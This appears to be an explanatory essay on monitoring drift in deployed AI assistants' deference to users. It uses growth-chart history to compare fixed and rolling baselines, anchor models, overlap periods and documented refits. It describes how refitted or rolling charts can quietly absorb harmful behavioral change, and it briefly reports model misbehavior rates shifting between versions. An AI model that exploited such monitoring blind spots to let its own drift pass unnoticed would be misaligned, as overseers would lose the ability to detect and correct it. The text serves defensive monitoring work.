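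The abilities of AI models are changing fast. The evaluation organization METR tracks this with the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase per year. The growth rate matters more here than the horizons, and it is also more reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

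A company's centile chart of time horizons would soon be out of date. Suppose one standard deviation on the chart corresponds to a doubling of the horizon. At the growth rate METR reports, the median would rise by 3.3 standard deviations in a year. An unchanged system that started the year at the median would be at the 0.04th centile on an updated chart a year later.

The normal range for deference may not move at the same speed, since a model can become far more capable and still give way to users just as often. The evidence on behavior is mixed. The balance of good and bad behavior in gpt-5-chat-latest reversed in under two months. But in OpenAI's record of ChatGPT conversations, the rate of a typical kind of misbehavior changed less from one model to the next than while a single model was in service. The company therefore has to check separately whether each measure is stationary, by asking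 its deployments the same questions every month and plotting the median.

Frequent upgrades also limit the interval a z-diff score can cover. A yearly score needs stable controls tested a year apart, which a company that replaces its model every six months will never have. The company can still calculate scores over shorter intervals, but for longer ones it has to rely on fixed limits and direct comparisons between models.

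### What happened when children changed

Makers of growth charts have updated their charts for one kind of change in children, which they accepted as healthy, but refused to adjust the curves for another.

The healthy change was in how parents feed infants. Grummer-Strawn, Reinold and Krebs recount in *Use of World Health Organization and CDC Growth Charts for Children* that the US government published new charts in 1977 and that the World Health Organization (WHO) then recommended z-scores derived from them for use worldwide. The infant data came from an Ohio study that ran from 1929 to 1975, according to Liegl and Pan. Almost all the infants in it drank formula. CDC replaced the charts in 2000, but only about a third of the infants in its new data were still breastfeeding at three months. Among American children born in 2007, the figure was 58%.

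Breastfed babies typically gain weight faster than formula-fed ones for the first few months and more slowly after that. On the CDC charts, a healthy breastfed baby therefore tended to drop through the centiles from about three months, and a doctor who didn't know the pattern might have advised the mother to switch to formula. The WHO charts of 2006 removed this false alarm. For children under two, WHO used only infants whose mothers had breastfed them for a year, 882 of the 1,743 enrolled.

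In 2010 the CDC recommended the WHO charts for American children under two. Among children aged 6 to 23 months, 7% to 11% had a low weight for their age on the CDC charts, but fewer than 3% of the same children did on the WHO charts. Part of the drop came from a lower cut-off (the 2.3rd centile instead of the 5th). WHO's *Child growth standards* (2025) reports that its new charts raised the measured rate of stunting, or low height for age, throughout childhood. Anyone comparing figures from before and after such a switch has to recalculate the old ones first.

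When CDC built its 2000 charts, it had survey data from 1988 to 1994. It used the heights but left out the weights of children aged six and over, because obesity had become more common. CDC explains that including those weights would have raised the 95th centile, so the charts would have classified fewer children as obese. WHO used even older data for its 2007 charts for ages 5 to 19. *Extending World Health Organization weight-for-age reference curves to older children* (Rodd, Metzger and Sharma, 2014) reports that WHO took American data from 1963 to 1975 and removed about 3% of the children, mostly because their weight was unhealthy for their height.

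By 2017–18, 19.3% of American children were above the 95th centile for body mass index (BMI, weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in meters). Liegl and Pan conclude that the definition of obesity is outdated. They are right that the label can mislead, since a child on the 95th-centile curve no longer has a higher BMI than 95% of children. But the old data reveal the difference between 5% and 19.3%. A chart refitted to the children of 2017–18 would hide it, because 5% of them would be above the 95th centile by definition.

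WHO suggests that the obesity epidemic could arguably have been detected earlier if an international standard had existed more than 30 years before. That is plausible, but a plain reference would also have shown the rise in weight if nobody had updated it. For detecting a shared change, keeping the chart fixed probably matters more than basing it on healthy children.

An old chart can still become unusable for extreme values. CDC's 2000 charts stopped at a BMI of 37 and had no curves above the 95th centile, so doctors could not use them to track children with severe obesity. That group had grown from 1% of children in the early 1970s to 6.1% in 2017–18. CDC (2022) extended the charts to a BMI of 60 and used data from 1999 to 2016 on children with obesity to add curves up to the 99.99th centile. It left the threshold for obesity unchanged. Similarly, if conversations become longer than its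 chart covers, an AI company could fit curves for the new lengths and leave the existing curves unchanged.

Removing unhealthy children by their weight breaks the rule against selecting units by the score the chart displays. For children aged two to five, WHO excluded weights more than 2 standard deviations above the median, which made up 2.7% of the measurements. Experts whom CDC consulted objected that these children were part of the real distribution. If the company dropped its top 2.3% of deployments in the same way and refitted the curves, about 18 of the 400 would lie above the new 97.7th centile instead of nine.

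### Fixed and rolling baselines

The CUSUM described earlier uses a fixed baseline, which comes from one period and stays the same. A rolling baseline comes from the most recent readings, such as those of the past year, so the limits move with the system.

Helm and colleagues compared the two in a simulation of AI agents that learn. Five agents, built on GPT-4o-mini, answered questions from their own stored notes and asked one another for information. Of the 50 questions, 40 had permanent answers and ten had answers that changed from time to time, as with a question about the weather. Agents that kept their first answer fell to about 20% accuracy on the changing questions, no better than guessing. Agents that gave priority to recent notes did much better. Continual change was therefore a sign that the group was working properly.

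The monitor reduced the whole group's answers to a single number at each step. With limits calculated from steps 100 to 300, the number soon fell below the lower limit and set off repeated false alarms. When Helm and colleagues recalculated the limits at every step from the previous 200 steps, the number stayed mostly within them. The test was somewhat easier for both methods than live monitoring would be, because the number for each step depended partly on data from later steps, which would not yet be available.

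A rolling baseline also absorbs harmful change if the change is slow enough. Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor using only the readings can avoid this trade-off. The company can have a reviewer read the conversations before it updates the baseline, since a reviewer can often tell learning from deterioration that way.

A fixed baseline can miss faults as well as raise false alarms. Suppose an update makes the assistants less deferential and the median at 10 turns falls from 20 to 14. If one deployment later drifts back up to 20, it has lost the whole improvement, but the old chart still places it at the 50th centile. On a chart refitted after the update, with the same standard deviation of 6, its z-score is +1 and still rising. The company needs a current reference to detect this deployment's drift, and an old one to detect a change shared by all deployments.

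### An update that moves every deployment

Suppose instead that each of the provider's updates makes all 400 deployments 3 points more deferential, and that the company refits its chart every month. For simplicity, all the deployments average 10 turns and the standard deviation stays at 6. The table gives the number of deployments above the z = +2 limit.

| Updates so far | Median score | Above the original limit of 32 | Limit on the refitted chart | Above the refitted limit |
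|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 9 | 32 | 9 |
| 1 | 23 | 27 | 35 | 9 |
| 2 | 26 | 63 | 38 | 9 |
| 3 | 29 | 123 | 41 | 9 |

On the refitted chart, every deployment keeps its z-score, just as it would if the month were a covariate. A deployment's z-score is (y − 20)/6 before the first update and (y + 3 − 23)/6 afterwards, which are equal. This holds for an update of any size, so a more precise test or a larger reference population would not help detect the shift. On the original chart, the number of flags triples after the first update.

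The refitted chart can even make the wrong deployment appear to have drifted. If one customer has kept the old model, that customer's deployment still scores 20 while the others now score 23. Its z-score falls from 0 to −0.5, the 31st centile, although it is the only one that hasn't changed.

Pooling the latest 12 months instead of using only the latest month delays the problem. In the first month after a single 3-point update, a typical deployment has a z-score of about 0.46 on the pooled chart. The z-score falls to 0.25 after six months and to zero after a year, so the company has a few months to notice the change before it disappears from the chart.

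Refitting is still useful for finding deployments that respond differently from the rest. If one deployment rises by 9 points after an update that raises the others by 3, its z-score goes up by 1 on the refitted chart and by 1.5 on the original, which includes 0.5 from the shared effect. The company needs both charts to separate a deployment's own change from the common one.

### A frozen reference and anchor systems

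The company should therefore keep its first satisfactory chart unchanged and plot every reading on both it and the current chart. It should also track the difference between the two charts' medians at a few fixed conversation lengths, because that difference is the total movement it has accepted as normal. Checking the readings against a fixed limit, such as giving way in no more than 5% of cases, would show whether the movement matters to customers.

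The frozen chart is reliable only if the measurement hasn't changed. To check this, the company can keep a few anchor systems, which are unchanged models that it retests whenever it tests the deployments. Kaplan compares calibrating a drift test to checking a laboratory scale against known weights, and here the anchors serve as the weights. If the deployments' scores change and the anchors' scores don't, the deployments have probably changed. If both change by the same amount, the cause is more likely to be the judge, the test program or the server.

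The fixed answers that Li proposed for monitoring a judge can reveal only a change in the judge. An anchor system produces new answers each time, so it also reveals a change in the test program or the server. The best anchors are open-weight models that the company runs itself with fixed settings and software. A dated version of a commercial model is a weaker anchor, because the provider may withdraw it and the company can't verify that it is unchanged. If one run of an anchor has a random error of 3 points, the company needs to average about ten runs a month to reduce the error to 1 point.

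The company should have at least two anchors with different levels of the behavior. Kaplan's retrained models suggest how to get them, since one copy can be healthy and another can have a fault of known strength. Suppose the two anchors give way in 20% and 40% of cases. The first judge in the earlier example scores them 22 and 34, and its replacement scores them 34 and 48. The old gap of 12 points has become 14, so the scale has stretched as well as shifted. A deployment that scored 46 with the old judge should now score

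34 + (14/12) × (46 − 22) = 62.

With only the first anchor, the company would have added 12 points to every score and predicted 58, and the 4-point error would have looked like drift. The conversion assumes that each judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on the anchors as on the deployments. This becomes less likely as the anchors age, because at the current rate of progress a two-year-old model may write quite differently from the systems it is supposed to calibrate. The company should replace its anchors one at a time and run each new one alongside the old ones for several months.

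### Overlap periods

Growth researchers use overlaps to connect measurements taken in different ways. Clinics measure children under two lying down and older children standing up, and a child is 0.7 to 0.8 cm longer lying down. Without an adjustment, a two-year-old would seem to shrink. WHO and CDC therefore measured some children both ways, WHO at 18 to 30 months and CDC at 24 to 36 months, and used the difference to connect the curves. CDC's charts for infants and older children also overlap from 24 to 35 months, so a doctor can plot a child on both before switching.

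The company needs an overlap whenever it changes the model or the judge, especially if it changes both at once. Suppose a new model gives way in 25% of cases instead of 20%, and the company adopts a new judge in the same month. The score rises from 22 to 37.5. If the new judge also scores the old model's answers, it gives them 34, so 12 points of the rise come from the judge and 3.5 from the model. Changing one at a time gives the same information but takes longer.

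An overlap needs to include only some of the deployments. Thirty may be enough, as in the earlier example of moving to a new server, if they include both short and long conversations. An overlap isn't possible with a silent update, because the old model is gone before anyone knows about the change. The company then has only its anchors and its stored answers, which it can score again.

### A written reason for each refit

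A company should decide in advance which events justify refitting its chart. If it refits whenever the alarms become inconvenient, any behavior will eventually fall within the chart's normal range. The following rules are a reasonable start.

| Event | What to do with the current chart |
|---|---|
| New judge or test program | Refit after an overlap, with converted or rescored readings |
| New model | Refit once reviewers have read conversations and accepted the change in behavior |
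| Conversations longer than the chart covers | Add curves for the new lengths and leave the others alone |
| Better evidence that some reference deployments were faulty | Remove them and refit |
| More flags than usual | Do not refit until someone has found the cause |

The table deliberately omits a calendar date for refitting the curves. A yearly review is sensible, but if it finds no reason to change the curves, refitting them would only build into them any drift since the last review.

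For each refit, the company should record the reason, the data it used and excluded, the change in the median and the number of deployments that gain or lose a flag. After the first 3-point update in the example, a refit would clear 18 of the 27 flagged deployments. Someone who has to record that number and the reason for the refit is more likely to ask whether the deployments have recovered or the limit has moved. CDC's explanation of why it left out the newer weights is a good one to follow, because CDC stated how the 95th centile would have changed if it had included them.

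The company should also keep the raw scores, not just the centiles. WHO developed an algorithm to convert old malnutrition rates to its new charts, which is useful where only the published percentages survive. With the raw scores and conversation lengths, a company can recalculate every past z-score on any version of the chart. An engineer can then check whether a deployment that seems to have improved since last year really did, or whether only the chart changed.
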